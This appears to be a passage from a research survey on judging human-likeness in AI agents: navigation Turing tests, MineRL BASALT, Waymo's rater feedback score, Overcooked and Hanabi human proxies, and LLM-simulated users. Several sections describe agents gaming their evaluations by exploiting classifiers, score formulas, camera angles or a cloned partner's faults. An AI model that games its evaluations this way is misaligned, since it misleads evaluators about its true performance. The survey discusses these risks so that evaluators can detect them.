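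| Study | Agent | Judges | Human–agent judgments | Judges' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Symbolic | 30 | 180 | 77% (mean) |
| 2021 | Hybrid | 30 | 180 | 84% (mean) |
| 2023 | Symbolic | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| 2023 | Hybrid | 50 | 300 | 83% (median) |
| 2023 | New agent | 92 | 552 | 50% (median) |

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Only the new agent passed.

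It passed without learning from any human recordings, so an agent can pass by avoiding what judges notice, even if it differs from people in other ways. A traffic simulator could also pass by replaying one convincing human drive for every car. Judges who see one pair at a time are unlikely to notice that all the drivers are the same.

### How much evidence a pass provides

Under this rule, an agent passes unless the judges show that they can detect it, so a small study makes passing easier. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 judgments of an imitator at the junction, and the judges correctly pick the human 58 times. The 95% interval for their accuracy is

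0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.58 ± 0.10,

or about 48% to 68%. The interval includes 50%, so the imitator passes, but judges who are right almost two times in three could also have produced this result. If their true accuracy is 58%, the evaluator needs about 300 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that it is above chance.

A better rule is to choose the highest acceptable accuracy for the judges in advance, perhaps 55%, and pass the imitator only if the whole confidence interval is below it. Even if the judges are right exactly half the time, this takes nearly 400 judgments.

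These calculations assume that the judgments are independent, which they often aren't. All 92 judges of the new agent in *Navigates Like Me* saw the same six pairs of videos. Their 552 judgments show fairly precisely how people judge those six pairs, but are much weaker evidence about the agent's other runs. An average can also hide differences between pairs. If judges were right 80% of the time on three pairs and 20% on the other three, their average would be 50%, even though they could tell the videos apart in every pair. Spreading the same number of judgments over many more clips, and reporting the results by clip, would address both problems.

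The median can also mislead, because a judge who sees six pairs can have only seven possible scores. Suppose 10 of the 92 judges got two pairs right, 40 got three and 42 got five. The median would be 50% and the agent would pass, even though 63% of all the judgments were correct. The real scores had quartiles of 33% and 67%, evenly placed around 50%, so nothing this extreme happened, but the mean is still a safer measure.

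### What judges look for

Milani and colleagues analysed 395 of the judges' explanations. The judges mostly mentioned how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a purpose. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but the accurate ones more often cited smooth movement as a sign of a human, while the others more often cited it as a sign of a machine. The verdicts therefore depend partly on what people believe machines are like, and those beliefs may change as machines improve.

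The judges also interpreted the question in different ways. The survey asked which character moved more like a human would in the real world. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games and only 2 were clearly about how people move in the real world, while the rest were unclear. One judge objected to a jump that would have injured a real person. Another thought bumping into a wall looked human because players get distracted. A driving study could have the same problem if some judges pictured a driver on a road and others pictured a player with a toy steering wheel.

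Certainty was a poor guide to accuracy. Judges were less certain about the symbolic agent than about the hybrid one, although their median accuracy was the same. The researchers suspect that judges were less certain because the symbolic agent's clips were shorter, averaging 8.3 seconds compared with 15.3 for the hybrid agent's. Short clips also leave out rare behaviour. If a driver creeps over the line once in twenty approaches, a judge who watches six approaches has about a 26% chance of seeing it.

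People's judgements may also depend on which other videos they see in the study. Devlin and colleagues asked two groups of judges to compare the hybrid agent directly with the symbolic one. The hybrid agent won 78% of these comparisons in the group that had also seen it paired with humans, but only 62% in the group that had seen the symbolic agent paired with humans. The researchers had matched the clips between the groups, so they suspect that seeing different agents changed the judges' standards.

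Judges who only watch can't test how an agent reacts. *Navigates Like Me* suggests letting them interrupt the agent, for instance by blocking its path. However, when earlier researchers put judges inside a game, some concentrated on playing and others on judging, which made the results unreliable. For driving, the judge's viewpoint also matters. A video from above clearly shows the gap to a cyclist, but a passenger would judge the braking better.

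### Classifiers in place of judges

Human judges are too slow to assess every version of a policy during training, so Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to distinguish human recordings from agent recordings. They tested the classifiers on players who had not appeared in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 85%, and the two best classifiers used only the character's position.

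In every pair with a human and an agent, most judges chose the human, so a classifier that identified the human also matched the majority verdict. But all six classifiers did poorly at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human-like. A developer could use such a classifier to confirm that an early imitator doesn't move like a person, but not to decide which of two imperfect versions moves more like one. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the classifiers as a reward, because a policy can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

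### Recent driving studies

*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used an interactive test. One person drove straight through a junction in a simulator while another vehicle, controlled by either a second person or the paper's model, turned left. The first driver then guessed which had controlled it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the model is "quite close" to human drivers. This kind of test can reveal when a driver doesn't react to others, but every judgment requires a person in a simulator, so collecting the hundreds needed to support such a conclusion is expensive.

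*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) asked people to rate videos of collision avoidance from three sources. The 44 judges in the analysis had backgrounds in transport engineering or related fields. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.763 (95% interval 0.590 to 0.830). The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the videos rather than between the judges.

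The researchers excluded seven other judges for inattention or systematic bias. Excluding inattentive judges is reasonable, but excluding those with unusual standards can make the remaining judges seem to agree more than people in general would. Evaluators should therefore set the exclusion rules before seeing the ratings. Transport engineers may also notice different things from the pedestrians the cars have to avoid.

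Whether a car drives like a human can affect safety as well as realism. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants noticed that automated vehicles drove differently from people, and some were frustrated because the vehicles' intentions were unclear. All the drivers who noticed a difference changed their own behaviour. Some sped up to merge in front, and others kept a larger distance. Someone evaluating a planner might therefore ask whether other drivers can tell what the car is about to do, which is narrower and more useful than asking whether it looks human.

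### Tasks without a reward in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competitions asked judges which agent had done a task better. There were four tasks, all in the video game Minecraft. Agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the village's style without damaging the village. It would be very hard to write a reward function for "scenic" or "in the same style", so each task came with a short English description and human demonstrations.

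*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the competition scored agents using human judgements. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same starting world, then chose the better one or called a draw. The organisers used a rating system called TrueSkill to estimate each agent's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from thousands of these comparisons. Beating a highly rated agent raises an agent's rating more than beating a low-rated one.

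The organisers rated each task separately, converted the ratings to a common scale and averaged them. The conversion was

score = (agent's rating − average rating) ÷ the larger of 1 and the standard deviation of the ratings.

If the standard deviation on a task is 2, an agent rated 2 points above average scores 1. If the agents are nearly equal and the standard deviation is 0.1, an agent rated 0.1 above average scores only 0.1. Without the minimum divisor of 1, that agent would also score 1, and a difference that might be noise could decide the competition.

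In 2021, the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth scored 0.05. Shah and colleagues thought another round of judging might reorder the top three. The winner, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall but between −0.23 and 0.15 on the other tasks, so its victory also depended on giving the four tasks equal weight. In a separate vote, judges also chose KAIROS's agent as the most human-like, although people had scripted parts of its behaviour.

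The 2022 competition added two expert human players to the comparisons. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these average scores:

| Player | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Second human expert | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.32 |
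| Random actions | −1.35 |

TrueSkill scores have meaning only within the group of agents being compared, so GoUp's score of 0.73 isn't evidence that it was better than KAIROS was a year earlier. Including the humans and the random agent makes the scores easier to interpret. GoUp clearly beat the cloning baseline, but it trailed the weaker human by a wider margin.

Giving each agent a single rating also assumes that judges apply one consistent scale. The navigation study by Devlin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Judges preferred the hybrid agent to the symbolic one in direct comparisons, but they were slightly better at telling the hybrid agent from a human. No single rating per agent can reproduce both results. Differences in judges and clips may explain the conflict, but an evaluator should still check whether the ratings predict the direct comparisons.

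### The cost of judging

In 2021, judges called about 80% of the comparisons a draw, which did little to show which agent was better. The 2022 organisers recruited experienced crowd workers, tested their knowledge of Minecraft and required a written reason for every choice. They discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. The share of draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, though the agents had also improved.

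*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published the 3,049 comparisons and reports that they took 273 hours, or over five minutes each. The data cover 17 agents and human players, which form 136 possible pairs on each of four tasks, so each pair had an average of fewer than six comparisons per task. TrueSkill makes this small number workable by combining evidence from shared opponents. Researchers can also compare a new agent with the stored videos without repeating all the old comparisons.

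The workers also answered several narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human-like. Their answers show differences that an overall preference can hide. For example, GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as the humans did, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. The random agent is a check on the judges, much as a blind planner is a check on a driving benchmark. It should score badly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village.

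### Waymo's rated paths

Comparing videos requires new judgments for every new policy. Waymo avoids this by having people rate a few possible paths once, then scoring each new plan by its closeness to those paths. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this *rater feedback score* with a dataset of 4,021 difficult situations recorded by cameras around the car.

Researchers used rules and an AI model to search driving logs for situations such as roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the automatic search selected 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Rule-based checks of driving behaviour can fail in these situations. A time-to-collision check needs the positions of other objects, which are hard to define for a flock of birds, and a check that penalises leaving the road may penalise the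 right response to an emergency.

The raters first chose the moment when the problem became visible. They were told to choose a frame where the car had already begun to respond, for instance by braking. The planner receives the car's recent motion, which may therefore hint at the right response.

A forecasting model then generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software grouped them by the driving decision they represented and selected a varied set, usually fewer than twelve. The raters chose three of these, including at least one they considered appropriate. Each path started with 10 points and lost some for every fault.

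| Dimension | Fault | Deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other danger | 2 |
| Legality | A breach of traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | A late response | 2 |
| Braking | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes or overreaction | 1 |

Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. The best path in each scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

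The deductions seem too lenient on danger. A path whose only fault is a near miss with a cyclist scores 8 points, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. The raters could also see how each path interacted with the recorded movements of other road users after the chosen moment. So a path may have scored well because a pedestrian happened to stop, even if a careful driver would have allowed for her not stopping.

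### Scoring a new plan

The evaluator compares the new plan with each rated path at three and five seconds. At three seconds, the plan matches a path if it is within 1 metre of it sideways and 4 metres along the road. At five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These limits apply at speeds of 11 metres per second or more. At lower speeds they shrink steadily, down to half that size at 1.4 metres per second or less.

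A plan inside the limits gets the path's full rating. For a plan outside them, the evaluator divides each error by its limit and calls the larger result d. The score is then

path's rating × 0.1^(d − 1),

so a plan at twice the limit keeps only a tenth of the rating. The evaluator takes the best result from the three paths at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

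Suppose a car approaches the commuter's junction at 6.2 metres per second, so the limits along the road are 3 metres at the three-second check and 5.4 metres at the five-second check. The raters gave 10 to a path that stops at the line, 7 to one that creeps over it and 4 to one that drives straight through. A new plan brakes late. At three seconds it is 2 metres ahead of the stopping path, so it scores 10. At five seconds it is 8.1 metres ahead, so d is 1.5 and its score against that path would be only 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2. But by then it is within the limits of the creeping path, so it scores 7. Its final score is (10 + 7) ÷ 2 = 8.5.

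The matching limits are loose for a junction. A plan that stopped five metres past the line could score 10 for matching the path that stops at the line, even if the raters had given 4 to a path ending exactly where the plan does, because the software takes the highest rating among the paths the plan matches. *NTR* (2026) instead describes giving each plan the rating of the closest path, which would be 4 here. Evaluators should check which rule their software applies.

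Scores can range only from 4 to 10, so they also don't show how bad a plan is. A plan that turns the wrong way gets 4, as does one that exactly follows a path rated 2. A sensible plan may also get 4 simply because none of the three paths represented it.

Xu and colleagues tested the score by checking that it rose with changes they expected to improve driving. It increased from 7.14 to 7.22 when they trained a model on the new dataset, to 7.30 when they added more cameras, and to 7.39 when the model sampled several plans. A more direct test would be to have new raters grade the models' own plans, then compare those grades with the scores.

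In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) achieved the best published result on the hidden test scenes, 8.135, by adjusting how strongly a planner's written reasoning influences its path. The previous best was 8.079. On a separate set of 358 scenes, successive versions of their method scored between 8.278 and 8.303, so the lead of 0.056 is only about twice that range.

### Disagreement with displacement error

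Across 19 entries, Xu and colleagues found only a weak tendency for plans with lower displacement error to score better against the raters' paths. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for six planners.

| Planner | Rater feedback score | Displacement error over 3 seconds (m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 1.206 |
| HMVLM | 7.736 | 1.327 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 1.356 |
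| NoRD | 7.709 | 1.250 |
| UniPlan | 7.692 | 1.308 |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | 1.351 |

Poutine is best on both measures, but NoRD has the second-lowest error and only the fourth-highest score. The rank correlation between a high score and a low error is 0.37. Xu and colleagues give UniPlan a score of 7.779, which would raise the correlation to 0.54. Both figures are very uncertain because there are only six planners.

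The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters dislike the way people drove. *FROST-Drive* (2026) defines displacement error on this benchmark as the distance from the highest-rated path, so both measures depend on the raters' opinions. But a second good way round an obstacle increases displacement error, while it can still earn credit in the rater score if one of the three rated paths takes it. Small deviations also increase displacement error without lowering the rater score.

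### Policies tuned to the ratings

Developers now also train on the rater feedback score. Poutine and NoRD used it as a reward, while AutoVLA used displacement error. Xu and colleagues report that training on a reward helped Poutine considerably more than AutoVLA, and they attribute the difference to Poutine being rewarded with the same score the benchmark uses. As with the NAVSIM score, a planner could also gain by exploiting the formula, for instance by learning how far past the line it can stop without losing points.

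BASALT deliberately allowed something similar. Its proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), told entrants to optimise for how the raters would judge their agents, and noted that in real applications the ratings would also have to correlate with real-world value. An agent can please judges who watch a short video by making its work look finished from the camera's angle. This is harder when judges can walk around the house or watch the next minute of the drive.

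After a policy has been trained on ratings, an evaluator should show its new behaviour to people whose ratings were not used in training. These judges should see longer clips than the original raters saw, from different viewpoints, including scenes where the policy's score rose most. If the score has risen but the new judges see no improvement, the policy has probably learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring method.

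## Testing stand-ins for human partners

A judge watching a video can say whether an agent looks helpful, but not how well the judge and the agent would work together. Somebody has to play with the agent to find that out. People are slow and expensive test partners, so developers often use a human proxy instead.

Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, and Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, both score how well a team did, but neither measures whether a player behaved like a person. A good proxy for a human partner should match people even where that lowers the score, as with the drivers at the narrow bridge. If an assistant cook earns 100 points with people and 140 with a proxy that cooks faster than they do, testing with the proxy overestimates how well the assistant works with people.

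### A proxy made from half the recordings

Developers usually build a proxy by setting aside some recordings of people playing together and cloning a policy from them. They then freeze the clone and pair it with each agent they want to test. They use the remaining recordings to train any agents that need human data.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced this method for Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In their simplified version of the game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They used five kitchens, including a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and a divided one where neither can finish a soup alone.

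For each kitchen, they kept between 12 and 17 recordings of two people, each about 1,200 time steps long. They split these at random into two groups and trained a model on each by behavior cloning. One model was available for training agents, and the other was the proxy for a human partner when testing them.

The researchers first discarded recordings of pairs that scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone. They also trained five versions of each model and picked a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model, because clones tend to play worse than the people they copy. Both decisions are understandable, but they select for skill, and a skilled model doesn't necessarily make the choices a person would. Discarding the weakest pairs also means that the test can't show how well an agent plays with a weak partner.

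When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in three kitchens and much worse in the other two. They also sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. The researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after three or more time steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had little other effect. But a person whose way is blocked would probably wait or go round, so any result that depends on how blocked cooks behave reflects the rule more than human behavior.

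### The same agents with real people

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with a changing population of other agents, and agents trained by reinforcement learning to work with the cloned training model. The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the proxy, they struggled to match even the cloned training model. Agents trained to work with that model did better with the proxy than the model itself and the other two groups.

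The team then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the cloned model scored highest in three kitchens and were about level with the best alternative in the other two. Over all the kitchens, they did significantly better than both alternatives, so the proxy had correctly identified the best type of agent.

The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this was because people adapt. In the cramped room, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same route, even when somebody was standing in the way. People learned to keep clear, which the proxy couldn't do. A proxy that can't learn will tend to exaggerate how much an inflexible partner hurts performance, and so to underrate self-play agents.

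To check how much a model's errors matter, the researchers also gave a planning program the cloned training model as its prediction of what the other cook would do. The program did well when that prediction was exactly right, but when its partner was the proxy, the two got stuck in loops. The training model and the proxy came from random halves of the same data, so they were probably more like each other than either was like a person.

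### Agents that exploit the proxy

Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits mistakes in the model of the partner. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) explain in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that an agent training with a cloned model can steer the game into situations that never came up between people. The clone's behaviour there is partly a guess, and if it happens to help the agent, the agent learns to seek out those situations. An Overcooked agent could, for example, learn to block the clone's path to trigger the random movement rule.

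An agent trained with one clone may do well with a second clone that has the same weaknesses. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, warn that methods trained against a proxy can easily exploit a proxy test. They therefore used their own proxy to test only the methods trained without human data, and compared all methods in games with 80 people. On their most complex kitchen, the best existing method was the one trained with a clone, contrary to earlier reports that methods using only simulated partners were better. A proxy test couldn't have settled this disagreement, because its result would have been suspect whichever method won.

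Keeping the test proxy's data separate is necessary but doesn't guarantee a reliable test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use 70% of the original Overcooked recordings for a training model and 30% for a proxy reserved for tests. That leaves the proxy with five recordings in each of four kitchens and three in the divided one. The two models also have the same design and are trained on the same group of players, so they can share faults despite using different recordings. A second proxy with a different design would be a useful check, since an agent that exploits one model's quirks is less likely to do equally well with both.

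### The Hanabi challenge

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from an online community whose members follow a shared but flexible set of conventions. They used all of these games to build four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, but published only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for entrants to learn from.

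The proxies stay on the organisers' server. An entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games, so nobody can train against the proxies or keep adjusting an agent to suit them. In an optional second part, the agent predicts human moves in games the organisers kept private.

Cloning alone produced fragile players. A Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores 0, so a clone that drifts into an unfamiliar position can soon lose everything. The researchers therefore continued training each clone by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. The training loss was

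(1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL divergence of the new policy from the clone,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. This version of the divergence averages over the clone's choices, so it penalises the new policy for dropping them. Suppose the clone gives a hint 80% of the time in some position and discards a card 20% of the time. A new policy that hints 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.04. One that hints 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.43, about ten times as much, because it has almost stopped discarding. Without the penalty, training produced policies that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

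The table shows the effect on each proxy. The last two rows use human games that the clones had not trained on.

| | Two players, A | Two players, B | Three players, A | Three players, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone's average score | 19.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Proxy's average score | 22.6 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Clone's games scoring 0 | 11.4% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Proxy's games scoring 0 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
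| Human moves the proxy predicted | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |
| Proxy's cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In the published games, people averaged 23.4 points with two players and 23.3 with three. The extra training therefore brought the proxies' scores closer to human scores, which is a better reason for the training than the higher scores alone. The three-player proxies still score about two points below the human average.

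### Three checks on the Hanabi proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues first checked whether the proxies could still play with the clones, and found that they could. When one proxy joined two three-player clones, the median score was at least 17 in every combination, although teams of only clones usually scored 0. The averages were much lower than the medians because many mixed games still collapsed. This is fairly weak evidence that the proxies are human-like, since each proxy started as a clone and the penalty kept it close to one.

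Predicting human moves is a stronger check because it uses new human games. The extra training lowered the two-player proxies' accuracy by 3 and 8 percentage points compared with the clones, and raised their cross-entropy by 0.05 and 0.07. Several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, so the researchers also measured top-4 accuracy in two-player games, which was 95%. The extra training thus made the proxies slightly less accurate in positions that people reach, but much steadier elsewhere.

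Finally, the researchers compared two habits. The first was how much players knew about a card when they played it, scored from 0 (nothing) to 1 (both colour and number). The second was how often players gave a hint when they could.

| | Knowledge of played cards | Hints given when possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, two players | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Proxies, two players | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
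| People, three players | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Proxies, three players | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The figures are close, but they are averages over whole sets of games. A proxy could give hints as often as people do but choose different hints or give them at different moments. Close averages are therefore only weak evidence that the proxy plays like people, though a large gap could have revealed a problem.

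None of these checks involved a person playing with a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation would compare how people score and feel when they play with proxies and with other people, and they leave this to future work. The proxies also represent one community's conventions. They take into account a partner's earlier moves in the same game, but they can't learn a partner's style over several games the way regular playing partners do.

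### Predicting people and playing with them

The challenge ranks agents by their scores with the proxies and, separately, by how well they predict human moves. These are the two-player results for the methods that have both scores and predictions. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction of human moves.

| Method | Human games used | Average score | Median score | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
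| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with a clone as partner | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, trained with many self-play agents | none | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Cloning, then self-play with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

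Of the seven methods, cloning predicts people best but plays worst with their stand-ins. The rank correlation between how well the methods predict and how well they score is −0.21, so for these agents neither ranking can replace the other.

The clone's poor score is partly due to its small training set, since the clones trained on more than 100,000 games scored 19 or more with copies of themselves. A prediction test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show how the clone's mistakes build up during a game. Off-Belief Learning avoids private conventions and plays competently in positions it reaches itself, so it can do well with partners whose moves it predicts less accurately.

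The cross-entropy figures also make some agents look stranger than they are. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that put nearly all their probability on one move, so they score very badly whenever a person picks a different but equally good one. A score of 10.82 means that the agent gave the human's move a typical probability of about 0.00002. Top-k accuracy would help to distinguish overconfidence from odd play.

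The averages also don't show how often a partner fails, which a person relying on it would want to know. Other-Play's median score was 19, but its average was only 13.91, because many games went well and others failed badly.

Dizdarević and colleagues also trained an agent with a clone built from the entire dataset. The agent averaged 22.59 with the proxies, compared with 19.41 for the version limited to the published games, and nearly equalled the proxies' own average of 22.76. It may have learned more of the community's conventions from the extra data. But its training partner was built from the same games as the proxies, so some of the gain could come from faults the partner and proxies share, and only games with people could show how much.

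### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving researchers have combined self-play with human data in a similar way. Cornelisse and colleagues used behavioral cloning to train a small policy on about 200 nine-second clips of people driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy's choices.

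The table compares this policy with self-play alone and with SMART, an imitator trained on 52 days of driving. The realism score is the one from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of data | SMART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| At-fault collisions with replayed people | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions with replayed people | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
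| Collisions among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |

The imitator, SMART, is the most realistic policy, yet it causes more than twice as many collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of data. As in Hanabi, the policy that best matches the recordings isn't the best at dealing with others. SMART was trained to stay close to recorded traffic and never practised among drivers who reacted to it, while the self-play policies practised almost entirely among such drivers.

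The small amount of human data also changed the style of driving. Drivers trained by self-play alone rushed, finishing a scene in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for drivers trained with the penalty. The share of collisions that changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. More human data did not raise the realism score further, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the cloned policy.

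Because replayed people can't react, the researchers count at-fault collisions separately, but someone still has to decide who is at fault. If a policy stops for no reason and a replayed car hits it, the policy isn't blamed, even though a real driver might also have hit it.

Replays can also hide a collision. Suppose the tested car slows early at the junction and then sets off anyway. A real oncoming driver might take the slowing as an offer to go first, pull out, and collide with the car. But if the driver waited in the recording, the replayed driver waits again, and the test records no collision.

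An agent can also overfit to replays. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies among replayed drivers, these policies caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of replay tests but collided in 0.8–1.2% of tests among copies of themselves. A team that looked only at the replay test would have chosen them over the self-play policies. The researchers also tested policies among rule-based drivers, who do react, though not as people would. They say it is still unclear how far any of these results would carry over to real roads.

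### Partners who change their behaviour

An imitator that matches the recordings perfectly can still fail once its partners start to behave differently. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove this for a mediator that advises several people, each with their own interests. Their example is an app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from an earlier version of itself.

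Suppose the old app sends the commuter along the ring road, which takes 30 minutes. If she turned off into a village lane, the app would send enough other cars down it to make her trip 35 minutes, so she has no reason to turn off. She never does, so the recordings don't show what the old app would have recommended if she had.

The new app copies every recorded recommendation exactly, so traffic is the same as before as long as everyone obeys. But after an unexpected turn into the lane, the app has no recorded recommendation to copy, and what it recommends happens to keep the other cars away. Taking the lane now takes 20 minutes. The commuter and her neighbours soon discover this.

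In economics and game theory, the *regret* of a set of recommendations is the most that anyone could gain by disobeying them. It was 0 minutes for the old app and is 10 minutes for the new one. Tang and colleagues prove that this gap in regret can grow in proportion to the length of the task, even when the imitator's occupancy distribution is identical to the expert's. The usual guarantee about returns doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed.

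More recordings of obedient drivers wouldn't help, because none of them would include the turn. Tang and colleagues offer two methods that limit the regret gap, but both have demanding requirements. One requires demonstrations that cover every relevant state, and the other, like DAgger, requires an expert who can still answer questions.

The theorem is about a mediator and a worst case, so it doesn't show that every imitator has this weakness. But the same thing could easily happen to a car that copies the commuter. If other drivers learn that it always gives way when they edge forward, more of them will edge forward. The commuter might have stopped giving way after the first few times, but her recordings come from a period when nobody was taking advantage of her.

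An evaluator can create some of these situations on purpose. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for Overcooked, much as programmers write tests for unusual inputs. In one test, the partner stands still, and the agent passes if it takes over the partner's work. In another, the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, and it passes if it moves aside. The researchers kept only cases where the right response was obvious. They varied the starting positions because small changes could alter what an agent did.

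No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A planning program the researchers designed by hand passed 95% of the tests with unusual partners that didn't require memory, so the tests were not impossible. Agents' test results often didn't match their average reward. For example, training from more varied starting positions helped agents pass more tests but lowered their average reward.

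### Language models in the role of the user

Developers of AI assistants also need stand-ins for human partners, and they commonly ask a language model to play the user. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, the model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning an order, and talks to the assistant being tested. The assistant can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the final records are correct.

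*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that few studies had directly compared the behaviour of these simulated users with that of real ones in interactive settings. Two larger studies have since had people play the customer on τ-bench.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The same assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference large enough to reorder many leaderboards. They then chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the assistant never completed with simulated customers to tasks it always completed. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With human participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%.

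That seems close only because large errors cancelled out. The gap at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that always failed in simulation, the assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of the gap at the extremes is probably due to chance, because the researchers set the difficulty levels from just five simulated runs. A task that failed all five might well succeed in a sixth, even with the same simulated customer.

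The simulated customers also represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English, with average gaps of 11.7 and 20.3 points. The assistant's success rate was also lower for the second group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6% for the first. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would not have seen this difference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators. They measured four kinds of behaviour: style of communication, how users gave information, how they asked for clarification, and how they reacted to errors. For each feature of behaviour, the similarity score is

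100 × 2 × (smaller value) ÷ (simulator's value + people's value).

If people are polite in 20% of their messages and the simulator in 60%, the score is 100 × 2 × 20 ÷ 80 = 50. An overall index averages the four behaviour scores with two others. One measures how closely the assistant's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. The table shows some of the results. Its first row compares groups of people with each other, and the error in success rates is averaged over levels of difficulty.

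| User | Style | Reaction to errors | Error in success rates | Overall index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
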